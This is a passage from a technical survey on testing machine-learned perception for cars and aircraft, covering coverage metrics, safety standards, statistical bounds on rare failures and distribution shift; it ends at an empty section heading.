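All these measures need someone to name the conditions or record them as numbers. An alternative is to let a network describe the images. In *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks through Test Case Diversity*, Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues (2021) pass each image through a network already trained on millions of photographs and take the values in one of its later layers as a list of features. They then compute the geometric diversity of a set of images $S$,

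$$G(S)=\det(VV^{\top}),$$

where each row of $V$ holds the features of one image. This is the squared volume of the shape that the rows span. For two images whose feature lists have length 1, it equals $\sin^2\theta$, where $\theta$ is the angle between them. It is 0 for duplicates, 0.25 at 30 degrees and 1 at a right angle.

A developer can measure diversity without labels or access to the model under test. But diversity is only a proxy for coverage, since a varied set of daytime scenes could score well without any night images. The features also depend on the photographs used to train the network that extracts them, and that network may have learned to ignore light haze.

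Other researchers looked inside the model under test. For conventional software, testers measure code coverage, the share of a program's lines or decisions that the tests execute, and life-critical aviation software has to meet a strict version of it. This tells them little about a neural network, whose program performs essentially the same arithmetic for every image. *DeepXplore* (2017) proposed neuron coverage as a replacement. A neuron is a unit in the network that combines its inputs into one number, and a test set covers it if at least one test pushes that number above a threshold $t$:

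$$NC(T,t)=\frac{|\{n \mid \exists x\in T: f(n,x)>t\}|}{|N|}.$$

Here $T$ is the test set, $N$ is the set of neurons and $f(n,x)$ is the output of neuron $n$ for input $x$. Suppose the tests push four of a network's six neurons above a threshold of 0, but only one above 0.75. Coverage would then be 67% at the first threshold and 17% at the second.

In *DeepXplore*, the 10,000 MNIST test images together covered 57.7%, 76.4% and 83.6% of the neurons in three networks, which suggested that ordinary tests left much unexplored. But *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) cites experiments in which 25 random inputs covered nearly every neuron. A neuron counts as covered after a single activation. If images of pedestrians on a fine day activate it, activating it again with images of pedestrians on a rainy night doesn't raise the score, even if the model misses every pedestrian in them.

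### Whether a coverage score predicts faults

Early studies reported that tests designed to raise neuron coverage exposed many errors. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) suggested that the tests probably did so because they came from a search for adversarial examples, inputs deliberately altered to make a model fail, rather than because they raised coverage.

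Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, tested the link directly. To raise coverage deliberately, they took two standard methods for generating adversarial examples and added a term that pushed inactive neurons to respond. Using different settings, they produced 2,095 test sets, containing over 200,000 images, for eight models that recognised digits, classified small photographs or predicted steering angles. Of 64 results, only two showed a strong positive correlation between coverage and the number of successful attacks, and 33 showed a negative one. Higher coverage also tended to make the images less natural, with a negative correlation in 44 results. The team warned against generating tests to maximise neuron coverage, though they did not call the measure useless.

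Coverage did not guide improvement well either. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2022) repeated and extended *Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality* (Yan, Tao and colleagues, 2020), using four datasets and nine models. It found no significant difference in quality between models retrained on generated images that raised coverage and models retrained on generated images that did not. Gradient attacks, which change an input in the direction that increases the model's error fastest, found more defects than a coverage-driven search. However, the coverage-driven search found some defects that retraining against gradient attacks did not repair.

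Adversarial examples are an unusual kind of fault, however, and a model used on the road is more likely to misclassify an unaltered image. Aghababaeyan and colleagues tested five models on natural images from four datasets. They grouped similar errors and counted each group as one fault, because many misclassified images may share a cause. Geometric diversity correlated positively with the number of faults, while the neuron-based measures showed no correlation and took much longer to compute.

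Defenders of coverage replied that the measures were crude and needed a better design. In 2023 Yuan and colleagues proposed a measure that avoids thresholds and scores how widely the neurons' outputs vary, including how they vary together. *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) showed that adding tests can lower this score. If two tests give a neuron the values +10 and −10, the variance is 100. Adding tests with values +5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5, although the larger set includes every test in the smaller one. Yuan's team ignored tests that lower the score, but this makes the result depend on the order of the tests. Shuffling the same images changed the score by up to 10.42%.

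Kim and colleagues also dispute the assumption that test sets which find more faults should have higher coverage. A set containing only known failures finds many faults but covers little of the domain. This objection weakens studies that judge coverage by adversarial success alone. It doesn't make neuron coverage a better guide to ordinary testing, because the correlation is still missing on natural images.

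*Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025), a survey, found no agreement on how to evaluate such measures. LeNet, a small network best known for reading digits, was the most common test subject, appearing in 50 studies. There is much less evidence on the measures that describe roads and weather. Sahu and Carlan combined coverage measures with other methods to enlarge test sets for stop-sign recognition and railway-track detection. The models' scores fell because the new images exposed weaknesses. But the procedure favours new images on which performance drops, so the fall does not show how much the coverage measures contributed.

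A low coverage score is therefore more informative to a safety engineer than a high one. If the cell for rainy nights is empty, no one has measured the model in those conditions. But a filled cell shows only that the dataset contains some such images, and working out how many are needed to bound a rare failure rate is a separate statistical problem.

### What standards and law require of the data

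Published rules ask for representative and complete data but generally leave the measure and the threshold to the developer.

For cars, the main standard is ISO 21448, published in 2022, on the "safety of the intended functionality". It deals with hazards that arise when nothing has broken but the design or the sensors cannot cope with a situation. It classifies scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developer knows about them. Developers must evaluate the known hazardous scenarios and reduce their risk. They must also search for unknown ones until they can argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. Counting the data for each condition on a list helps with the known scenarios but does little to reveal unknown ones, because a hazard that depends on an unlisted attribute does not show up as a gap in the count. Sahu and Carlan note that the standard requires datasets to approximate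 the real world well but offers no practical guidance on collecting them.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, addresses AI in road vehicles. It is a "publicly available specification", which ISO can issue faster than a full standard. It treats a dataset as an engineered product with its own requirements, design, verification and maintenance, but sets no general figure for sufficient coverage.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is more specific about method. As Stefani and colleagues describe its guidance, applicants have to state requirements for the completeness and representativeness of their training, validation and test data, then verify that the test data cover the whole operational design domain to the necessary level. EASA anticipates pairwise coverage for combinations of attributes. In the twelve-attribute example, a set of 50 scenes with pairwise coverage would still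 leave at least 60% of the three-way groups unseen. EASA also names statistical tests for representativeness, such as the chi-squared test, which checks whether data could plausibly come from a given distribution. With very large datasets, this test rejects data for even trivial differences. It rejected the time-to-closest-approach data, although their divergence from the target was only 0.0002. EASA prescribes no numerical thresholds for the measures that the team used instead. In August 2026 Stefani and colleagues still described these means of compliance as "anticipated".

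A voluntary guideline on machine-learning quality from Japan's National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology (AIST) distinguishes the "coverage" of a dataset from its "uniformity". Coverage requires enough data for each identified case, including rare ones, while uniformity requires cases to appear about as often as they do in use. With a fixed budget the two conflict, because every extra image of a rainy night replaces an image of something more common. Developers have to balance them according to the risk.

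Article 10 of the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires training, validation and test data for high-risk systems to be relevant, sufficiently representative and "to the best extent possible, free of errors and complete" for the intended purpose. The data must also reflect the geographical, behavioural or functional setting in which people will use the system. The article does not define "sufficiently" or give a measure of representativeness. It applies to many AI-based medical devices, but not directly to cars and aircraft, which the Act leaves to separate safety laws. The European Commission must take the Act's requirements into account when it adopts new AI rules under those laws.

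## How much testing it takes to bound rare failures

If a coverage table shows that a dataset includes rainy nights, a developer still has to work out how low a failure rate those examples can support. Suppose a model makes no mistakes in $n$ independent trials and its true failure rate is $p$. The chance of such a clean run is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of $p$ at which this chance falls to 5%:

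$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

Testing 3,000 images without a miss supports a claim of at most one miss in 1,000. If the true rate were higher, the test would have had a better than 95% chance of exposing at least one miss. The 95% describes how demanding the test was, not the probability that the model is that good.

Raising the confidence to 99% takes only about 50% more trials, because the 3 becomes 4.6, but claiming a rate ten times lower takes ten times as many. The bound applies only to the mix of conditions in the test. If 300 of the 3,000 images show rainy nights, the clean run supports only a claim of at most one miss in 100 on rainy nights.

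### How many miles a road test needs

In the RAND report *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock applied this calculation to automated cars. Their benchmark was the 2013 death rate on American roads, 1.09 per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by that rate gives about 275 million miles that the cars would have to drive without killing anyone. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years. A single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles.

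A run without failures shows only that the cars are probably no worse than the benchmark. Kalra and Paddock also calculated the mileage needed to measure a failure rate precisely and to show that the cars are better than human drivers.

| What the test should show, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than that of human drivers, if no failures occur | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
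| Rate to within 20%, if it equals that of human drivers | 8.8 billion miles | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate below that of human drivers, if it is in fact 20% lower | 11 billion miles | 161 million | 65 million |

The figures in the last row give the test an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. For deaths, the fleet of 100 cars would need to drive for about 500 years. If the cars were only 5% safer than human drivers, the required distance would rise to 215 billion miles. Crashes and injuries are common enough for road tests to measure, but a low crash rate does not establish a low death rate, because fatal crashes may have different causes.

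These calculations assume that the software and driving conditions stay the same throughout the test, and that each mile is independent of the others. Developers usually break the first assumption by updating the software as they test. Koopman, Kane and Black (2019), in *Credible Autonomy Safety Argumentation*, point out that a repair can introduce a new fault. Without engineering analysis to rule this out, the mileage count has to restart after every repair. If the fleet of 100 cars received an update every month, each version would cover only about 1.8 million miles. Even if no deaths occurred in those miles, the upper bound would be about 164 deaths per 100 million miles, 150 times the human rate.

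The miles are not independent either. Every car in a fleet has the same software defects, and a blizzard or pedestrians in Halloween costumes can affect many of them on the same day. A thousand cars driving through one snowstorm provide much less evidence about how the software handles snow than the same number driving through different storms.

Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, accept the constant rate as a first approximation in some cases. For example, a simple safety monitor built without machine learning might prevent most of the model's errors from causing accidents. If the monitor stays the same while the model changes, the overall accident rate may be fairly stable, but that has to be argued for each vehicle.

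### Estimating what has not been seen

The 3/n bound treats all failures alike. Developers also want to know how many kinds of situation their data have missed entirely, and the data contain some information about this. Suppose a team has logged 5,000 unusual events and sorted them into types, such as "animal on the road" or "load falling from a lorry". Forty of the types occur exactly once. The Good–Turing estimate of the share of future events that will belong to a type not yet in the log is

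$$\hat U = \frac{f_1}{n} = \frac{40}{5{,}000} = 0.8\%,$$

where $f_1$ is the number of types seen once and $n$ is the number of events. To see why, remove one event from the log at random and check whether its type still appears among the others. The type disappears only if that event was the sole example, which is true of 40 events in 5,000.

Alan Turing developed the Good–Turing method while breaking Enigma codes in the Second World War, according to *STADS* (2018), which applied it to software. Ecologists use related methods to estimate how many species in a forest remain undiscovered. In *Assurance in Software Testing*, Böhme (2018) proposed using such methods to decide when to stop fuzzing, the automated testing of a program with huge numbers of generated inputs. He had met a company whose fuzzer was part of the security certification of medical devices. The certification scheme did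 not specify how much fuzzing was enough, so individual researchers decided from experience. If no test has exposed an error, any future error must belong to a new type of behaviour. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next test will show a new type of behaviour is therefore an estimated upper limit on the chance that it will expose an error.

The number of types seen exactly twice, $f_2$, helps to predict what more data would reveal. The estimated number of types still missing is $f_1^2/(2f_2)$. With ten types seen twice in the driving log, this gives 1,600/20 = 80. By Böhme's formulas, doubling the data with another 5,000 events should reveal about 31 of the 80 and reduce the unseen share from 0.8% to about 0.5%.

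All these figures depend on how the team divides events into types. The estimate is 100% if each of the 5,000 events counts as its own type, since all are then singletons, and zero if the only type is "something unusual". *Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) examines how much of a dataset belongs to types with too few examples. In recordings from body-worn motion sensors, subdividing 14 activities by the sensor's tilt and the intensity of the movement produced 78 types and raised the poorly covered share, although the recordings were the same.

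With a still finer division of another set of recordings, about 95% of the recordings belonged to types with fewer than five examples. The figure was also 95% for 275 hospital admissions sorted by diagnosis code. Pal and colleagues took this agreement as evidence of a general property of machine learning, but it is weak evidence because most detailed diagnoses will have only a few admissions in a sample of 275. They also calculated the 95% figures from observed frequencies instead of the Good–Turing formula, so types missing from the data contributed nothing.

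Even when situations are sorted into sensible types, a system won't necessarily fail in a type it hasn't seen. A car that has never encountered a llama on the road may still brake for one correctly. Good–Turing estimation also assumes that future events come from the same distribution as the logged ones, so a log from Arizona is weak evidence about the share of unseen situations in Norway.

### The heavy-tail argument

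The number of rare types also determines how much a developer gains by repairing the failures found in a road test. *Software Risk and Autonomy* (Koopman, 2018), a set of slides for a NASA workshop, describes two imaginary vehicles that each meet an unsafe surprise once per million miles. The first vehicle's surprises come from 100 types, each occurring once per 100 million miles, and the second's come from 100,000 types, each occurring once per 100 billion miles. The table compares the two after a billion miles of testing, assuming every repair works. The last row adds the Good–Turing estimate for the surprises in each log.

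| | 100 types of surprise | 100,000 types of surprise |
|---|---|---|
| Surprises during the test | About 1,000 | About 1,000 |
| Types seen | All, about ten times each | About 1%, nearly all of them once |
| Distance between surprises after the repairs | Practically no surprises left | 1.01 million miles |
| Estimated share of future surprises that are of new types | Almost zero | About 99% |

Both vehicles have the same failure rate during the test, and the developers fix about 1,000 surprises in each. One vehicle ends up almost free of surprises, while the other improves by 1%. A distribution is called heavy-tailed when very many rare types together make up a substantial share of events. Koopman compares it to a lottery, where a record of a million tickets will probably contain no jackpot, even though the jackpot accounts for much of what matters.

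The argument depends on how often the rare types occur, which no one has measured well for driving. Koopman put a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution" on his slide. The real distribution may well lie between his two examples. Suppose half of the surprises come from 50 common types and half from 50,000 rare ones, with the same frequencies as before. A billion miles of testing and repair would then double the distance between surprises to about 2 million miles, and progress would almost stop after that.

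The example also assumes that each repair removes only one type of failure. If adding images of people in yellow raincoats also teaches the model to recognise people in yellow costumes and yellow work clothes, one repair removes several types. But a team can check its failure log. If nearly every new failure is of a type it has never seen before, the Good–Turing row suggests that repairing failures individually will not help much.

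### Using evidence from before the road test

Kalra and Paddock's calculation leaves out what developers knew about a car before testing it on the road. Bayesian inference includes that knowledge in a prior, a probability distribution over possible failure rates, and updates the prior with the test results. But few engineers can justify a complete distribution, and when failures are rare the result depends heavily on the prior's shape.

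Zhao and colleagues therefore ask for much less. An engineer might be 90% confident that a car's death rate is at most $\varepsilon$, a target far below the human rate. Many priors fit this statement. Conservative Bayesian inference uses whichever of them gives the least favourable conclusion. After $n$ miles without a death, the probability that the true rate is at most $p$ is then at least approximately

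$$\frac{\theta e^{-\varepsilon n}}{\theta e^{-\varepsilon n}+(1-\theta)e^{-pn}},$$

where $\theta$ is the engineer's initial confidence. Suppose the target is a hundred times safer than human drivers and the engineer wants 95% confidence that the car is at least as safe as they are. With an initial confidence of 90%, this takes about 69 million miles. With 50%, it takes 273 million, almost the same as in the RAND calculation, and with 10% it takes 476 million.

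The reduction in testing therefore comes entirely from the initial confidence, which has to be justified by other evidence. Zhao and colleagues suggest using simulation, the record of similar systems, and formal verification of a simple safety monitor that can stop the car. If an engineer is 90% confident without good reason, the test will be only a quarter as long as it should be.

In the example with 90% initial confidence, one death during the test raises the requirement from 69 million miles to about 1.6 billion. The increase depends on the lowest plausible death rate, which the method needs as an input. This rate can't be zero, because a tyre can always burst, and Zhao and colleagues illustrate it with $10^{-15}$ per mile. Once a death has occurred, the least favourable prior is one in which a safe car would have this tiny rate, so the death is strong evidence that the car is not safe.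 An earlier version of the study, *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019), compared methods for a case with 43 deaths, and the conservative method required 10 to 20 times more miles than the others.

### Testing where failures are likely

Most random tests cover safe situations. DNV's *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI* gives the example of one car following another, where a collision is possible only if the leading car brakes abruptly while the gap is small for the speed. Suppose these conditions occur in one encounter in a million and lead to a crash 20% of the time. The crash rate is then one in 5 million encounters, and measuring it to within 20% by random testing would take about 480 million encounters.

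Importance sampling over-represents the dangerous situation in the test and reweights the results, as in the earlier example of cats and dogs. If $P(x)$ is the probability of situation $x$ in real traffic and $Q(x)$ its probability in the test, each failure counts with weight $P(x)/Q(x)$:

$$\hat p = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[\text{failure in } x_i]\,\frac{P(x_i)}{Q(x_i)}.$$

In a simulator, the tester could make half of 1,000 encounters dangerous. About 100 of those 500 would end in a crash, and each crash would get a weight of one in a million divided by one half, or 0.000002. The estimate is 100 × 0.000002 / 1,000, again one crash in 5 million encounters. It is about as precise as before, with 480,000 times fewer tests.

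This method requires the tester to know more. If abrupt braking at a short distance happens three times as often as assumed, the true crash rate is three times the estimate. The tester also has to know which situations cause failures, because a dangerous situation that never comes up in the 1,000 encounters adds nothing to the estimate, however deadly it is. Finally, the simulated car has to fail when the real one would. A simulator that renders rain badly may leave out the images that the perception model cannot handle. Running more simulated encounters does not correct any of these errors.

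Adaptive methods use early results to decide what to test next, which reduces the need to know the dangerous situations in advance. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues, 2018) applied adaptive importance sampling to a complete driving system, including its learned perception and control. Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues later developed a method that searches for different kinds of failure and estimates how often they occur. A safety claim needs more than a search, because a search that finds no failures does not bound the risk. Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* argues that the space of inputs is so large that a search may miss catastrophic behaviour.

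Rarity also makes these methods harder to build. Some automated driving researchers call this the "curse of rarity", and it adds to the difficulty of handling the many variables in each road scene. If one recording in a million shows a dangerous event, a random batch of 1,000 recordings has a 99.9% chance of containing none. A program trained on such batches learns almost nothing about danger from most of them. Dense reinforcement learning tries to solve this by training simulated traffic to create dangerous encounters and removing uneventful moments from the training data. As with other forms of accelerated testing, the estimated failure rate is only as realistic as the simulated traffic and sensors.

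### Extrapolating from near misses

A test with no failures may still contain near misses. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) used near misses to predict failures that had not yet occurred. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so a question it has answered safely may have a small chance of producing a harmful answer. The team measured this chance for each of several hundred questions and extrapolated from the ten highest values using extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that describes the largest values in a sample and is used to forecast floods.

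If $Q(n)$ is the chance of harm that only one question in $n$ exceeds, their method assumes that

$$-\ln Q(n) = C\,n^{-k},$$

with $C$ and $k$ fitted to the ten riskiest questions. Suppose the riskiest question in 100 has a 0.0045% chance of producing harm, and the riskiest in 1,000 has a 0.67% chance. The negative logarithm has halved from 10 to 5. If it halves again with each tenfold increase, the figure is 8% for the riskiest question in 10,000 and 29% for the riskiest in 100,000.

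Jones and colleagues tested the method on Claude models from 2024, using requests for instructions to make dangerous substances. They used 900 questions to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, and 86% of these forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all combinations of sample size and model, 72% were that close. Underestimates are the more dangerous error because they make a system look safer than it is. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

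A factor of ten is still a wide margin for a safety claim, and the largest extrapolation was a thousandfold. The small and large samples also came from the same distribution, so the results do not show whether the forecasts stay accurate when users ask different things. For a car, the method would need a continuous measure of how close each situation came to failure, such as the smallest gap to another vehicle. If the test contains no wheelchair users, the method could give little warning that a model misses them but handles everyone in the test correctly.

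### From a model's error rate to a system's safety target

A perception model's error rate is usually much higher than the accident rate the whole system must achieve. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) works through the relationship for an aircraft system that warns pilots when they taxi towards a "No Entry" sign. The safety assessment allows the learned component to miss a sign in at most 2 of every 10,000 taxi operations. This target is modest because the warning is a backup for pilots, who are supposed to see the sign themselves.

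The camera supplies 12 images as the aircraft approaches, and the system confirms a sign if the model detects it in at least six. It therefore fails only if the model misses the sign in seven or more. With a miss rate of $q$ per image, and independent misses, the probability of this is

$$P(\text{failure}) = \sum_{m=7}^{12}\binom{12}{m}q^m(1-q)^{12-m}.$$

At $q = 0.1$, the result is 0.5 in 10,000, well within the target. The system would still meet the target at $q = 0.124$. So a model that misses one image in ten could be good enough for a system that may miss only one sign in 5,000.

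However, consecutive images of one sign are not independent. Suppose that in 1% of approaches a low sun makes the model miss the sign in every image, and that it misses 9.1% of images in the other approaches. Its average miss rate is still 10%, but the system fails in at least 1% of approaches, 50 times the allowed rate. Pai acknowledges that the images are not independent. He assumes independence only to set the requirements, and says that engineers must verify them with realistic, correlated images.

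The size of the test depends on the unit counted. Pai calculates that about 26,400 independent images are enough to estimate the error rate per image with the precision he wants. A 15-minute video may contain that many images, but they show only a few signs in one kind of weather. By the 3/n rule, checking the target for the whole component directly would take about 15,000 independent approaches without a failure. If a missed sign could destroy the aircraft and the target were one failure in a billion, the same rule would require 3 billion approaches.

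## What distribution shift does to a trained model

If a car passes its tests on dry autumn roads and its owners then drive it through a wet winter, the test results no longer guarantee how well it will work. How much harm this does depends on what has changed.

### Three kinds of shift

Let $p(x,y)$ be the probability of meeting the input $x$ together with the right answer $y$. It can be written in two ways:

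$$p(x,y)=p(x)\,p(y\mid x)=p(y)\,p(x\mid y).$$

With $p_0$ for the training distribution and $p^*$ for the distribution in use, the three standard kinds of shift are as follows.

| Kind | What changes | What stays the same | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | $p_0(x)\neq p^*(x)$ | $p(y\mid x)$ | A car trained mostly by day drives mostly at night, but a pedestrian is still a pedestrian |
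| Label shift | $p_0(y)\neq p^*(y)$ | $p(x\mid y)$ | A disease becomes more common, but its symptoms are the same |
| Concept shift | $p_0(y\mid x)\neq p^*(y\mid x)$ | Possibly $p(x)$ | A sign reading "50" means 50 km/h in France and 50 mph, about 80 km/h, in Britain |

Label shift can make an alarm less reliable even if the disease looks the same in every patient. Suppose an alarm flags 60% of patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and 10% of patients without it. In a hospital where 7% of patients have sepsis, 31% of the alarm's warnings are correct, compared with only 11% in a hospital where 2% have it.

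The kind of shift also affects the remedy. *Diagnostic Runtime Monitoring with Martingales* (Hindy, Luo and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an aircraft that uses a camera to taxi along the centreline of a runway. If the camera degrades, the images change but the aircraft's deviations from the centreline do not, and the engineers should replace the camera. At a new airport with a wider runway, both the images and the deviations change, and they should collect new data and retrain the model.

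Distribution shift is a property of many samples. One image of a bear on the road may be a rare draw from the old distribution, and recognising such an image is a separate task from detecting a shift. A distribution can also shift without producing any unusual images, for example if a delivery firm that used to run its vans mostly by day now runs them mostly at night.

Hindy and colleagues' monitor shows why one sample is not enough to detect a shift. A small network classifies samples as new or old. Each correct answer multiplies a running score by about 1.46, each wrong answer multiplies it by 0.54, and the monitor raises an alert when the score reaches 100. If nothing has changed, the network does no better than chance, and the probability of a false alert is at most 1%. Even a network that was always correct would need 13 samples to reach 100. In a flight simulator, the alert came after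 an average of 15 samples for a noisy camera and 22 for a new airport.

### The same model under a different mix of conditions

The DENSO engineers' four conditions show how a shift can lower a model's accuracy even when the model has not changed. Suppose a model has the accuracies below, and the mix of conditions in use is the reverse of the mix in the test data.

| Condition | Accuracy | Share of test data | Share in use | Share in use ÷ share of test data |
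|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine day | 99% | 40% | 10% | 0.25 |
| Fine night | 95% | 30% | 20% | 0.67 |
| Rainy day | 96% | 20% | 30% | 1.5 |
| Rainy night | 85% | 10% | 40% | 4 |
| Overall accuracy | | 95.8% | 91.7% | |

The model is as accurate in each condition as before, but its overall error rate has nearly doubled, from 4.2% to 8.3%. A developer who knows the new share of each condition can calculate the new rate without collecting more images.

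The table cannot show a shift within one condition. Suppose three quarters of the rainy-night test images show drizzle, where the model is right 90% of the time, and one quarter show heavy rain, where it is right 70% of the time. Together these give the 85% in the table. If a bad winter reverses the proportions, accuracy on rainy nights falls to 75%. A developer who compares only the shares of the four conditions would miss this shift, because rainy nights are as common as before.

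### Importance weighting

The last column of the table contains importance weights. Under covariate shift, the expected loss in use equals a weighted average over the training distribution:

$$\mathbb{E}_{p^*}[\,l\,]=\mathbb{E}_{p_0}\!\left[\frac{p^*(x)}{p_0(x)}\,l\right].$$

Testers use the same correction after oversampling dangerous situations, but they choose what to sample, while a developer facing a shift has to work with the data already collected. The weights can correct a test score, as in the table, or multiply each example's loss during training, so that a mistake on a rainy night counts 16 times as much as one on a fine day. They may have little effect in a large network that already fits every training example almost perfectly, because the losses they multiply are close to zero.

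Weighting also makes an estimate noisier. An estimate from $n$ weighted examples is roughly as precise as one from

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

unweighted ones. With the weights in the table, 10,000 test images are worth about 4,500.

The method fails where the training data contain no examples. Suppose snow makes up 10% of driving in use, but no image in the dataset shows it. The weight for snow would be 10% divided by zero, and there would be no image to apply it to. If the model is right 91.7% of the time in the remaining driving, its overall accuracy could be anything from 82.5% to 92.5%, depending on its accuracy in snow. A single snowy image among 10,000 hardly helps. Its weight would be 1,000, so the model's answer on that one image would determine ten percentage points of the score.

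Weighting also requires the right answer for each input to stay the same. Reweighting data from French roads, where "50" means 50 km/h, cannot train a model to read a British "50" as 50 mph, or about 80 km/h.

### What theory can guarantee

The simplest general guarantee, as Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, present it, limits the change in a model's accuracy to the distance between the two distributions:

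$$|\text{acc}_{p_0}(h)-\text{acc}_{p^*}(h)|\le d(p_0,p^*).$$

One such distance is the total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the shares. For the table, it is ½ × (30% + 10% + 10% + 30%) = 40%. The theory therefore guarantees an accuracy of at least 55.8%, while the true accuracy is 91.7%.

A finer bound, usually credited to the computer scientist Shai Ben-David and colleagues, takes account of which models the developer could have trained. It states that

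$$\varepsilon^*(h)\le \varepsilon_0(h)+\tfrac12\, d_{\mathcal H\Delta\mathcal H}(p_0,p^*)+\lambda,$$

where $\varepsilon^*(h)$ is the error of model $h$ in use and $\mathcal H$ is the set of candidate models, for instance every possible setting of a network's parameters.

- $\varepsilon_0(h)$ is the model's error under the training distribution, which an ordinary test set measures.
- The middle term measures the distance between the inputs. For any two models in $\mathcal H$, one can compare how often they disagree on training inputs with how often they disagree on inputs in use. The term is the largest gap between those two rates over all pairs of models. It needs no labels, so developers can estimate it from raw recordings.
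- $\lambda$ is the lowest total error, $\varepsilon_0+\varepsilon^*$, that any single model in $\mathcal H$ could achieve on the two distributions.

To prove the bound, let $h'$ be the model that achieves $\lambda$. In use, $h$ can be wrong only where $h'$ is wrong or the two disagree. Their rate of disagreement in use exceeds their rate in training by at most the middle term. In training, they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong. Adding these inequalities gives the result. With a test error of 4%, a middle term of 6% and a $\lambda$ of 3%, the error in use is at most 13%.

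The weak point is $\lambda$, because measuring it takes labelled data from the new conditions, which developers usually lack. In the speed-sign example, the middle term is zero if the model sees identical pictures in both countries. But any answer that is right in France is wrong in Britain, so $\lambda$ is at least 100% and the bound is useless. A developer who looked only at the unlabelled pictures would conclude that nothing had changed.

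The middle term also grows with the flexibility of the models. A large network can have two parameter settings that agree on everything except snow, so if 10% of driving takes place in snow and the training data include none, the term is at least 10%. The bound covers only average error, not rare failures.

### How accuracy before and after a shift are related

Since the bounds are so loose, researchers have relied on experiments. ImageNet-C, released in 2019, adds noise, blur, weather effects and digital artefacts to ImageNet photographs at five intensity levels. WILDS collects natural shifts, such as satellite images from later years and tissue samples from another hospital. Many researchers developed special training methods for such shifts. *Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026) recounts that experiments on the DomainBed test bed showed careful ordinary training could match or beat many of these methods.

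Miller and colleagues trained more than 3,000 models, from simple classifiers to large neural networks, and tested each one on data from its training distribution and on data from a shifted one. When they rescaled the two accuracies to stretch the ends of the range and plotted one against the other, the models often lay close to a straight line. The line explained 99.6% of the variation across 219 models tested on a newly collected version of ImageNet, and 98.4% across 162 models trained on satellite images from 2002 to 2013 and tested on images from 2016 to 2018. Training for longer or on more data of the same kind moved a model only along the line.

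Where such a line holds, a developer can choose between models using ordinary test data, because the best model before the shift will probably be the best after it. But accuracy was usually lower after the shift, and estimating the drop requires some labelled data from the new conditions.

The pattern did not hold for a medical task, recognising tumours in tissue samples from a hospital that had contributed no training data. Hospitals stain and photograph tissue differently. Models that were about 95% accurate on samples from the training hospitals were anywhere from 50% (chance) to 95% accurate on samples from the new one, so ordinary test accuracy was almost no help in choosing between them.

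Accuracy after a shift can even fall as ordinary accuracy rises. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, trained more than 400 models to name objects in satellite images. They arranged the training data so that the region often indicated the correct answer, and corrupted the labels with a probability of 50%. Among models that had memorised all their training labels, including the wrong ones, those with higher ordinary accuracy did worse on the shifted data. The relationship was positive again when the labels were clean, or when training stopped before the models had memorised everything. The experiment shows that a reversal is possible, but few real datasets have labels that bad, so it doesn't show that reversals are common. Developers still have a reason to check their labels before assuming that higher ordinary accuracy means higher accuracy after a shift.

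### Models trained on web-scale data

Foundation models, which learn from huge general collections of images and text, have made the older benchmarks less informative. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) points out that the web contains many blurred, noisy and badly compressed pictures. A model trained on such pictures may do well on ImageNet-C because it has seen the same defects before, in which case the test no longer involves a shift.

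Li and colleagues therefore invented six distortions that are very unlikely to appear online, such as covering a photograph with patches from other images. One large web-trained model sorted undistorted photographs into 16 categories with 99.8% accuracy, but its accuracy fell to 24.6% on the patched ones. People also found the task hard, and the best of the 58 vision models tested matched or beat the best of 19 volunteers, who saw each image for 2.5 seconds. But models and people often failed on different images, so a person cannot reliably predict where a model will go wrong.

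*VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) found the same mismatch in models that answer questions about images. Severe darkening lowered accuracy by an average of 1.6 percentage points, while a mild blur, like that of textured glass, lowered it by 8.1. The largest drops, up to 34 points, came from changes such as resampling and warping the image. An engineer who judged test images by eye would probably worry about the dark ones and overlook a resizing step in the car's software. The 11 models were open-weight systems with at most 30 billion parameters, so larger proprietary models may do better.

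Average accuracy also hides large differences between places. *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition* (2026) tested BioCLIP 2, a foundation model for biology, without retraining it, on pictures from 546 automatic wildlife cameras. Accuracy exceeded 90% at 161 cameras but was between 50% and 80% at 162 others.

### Driving models in unfamiliar conditions

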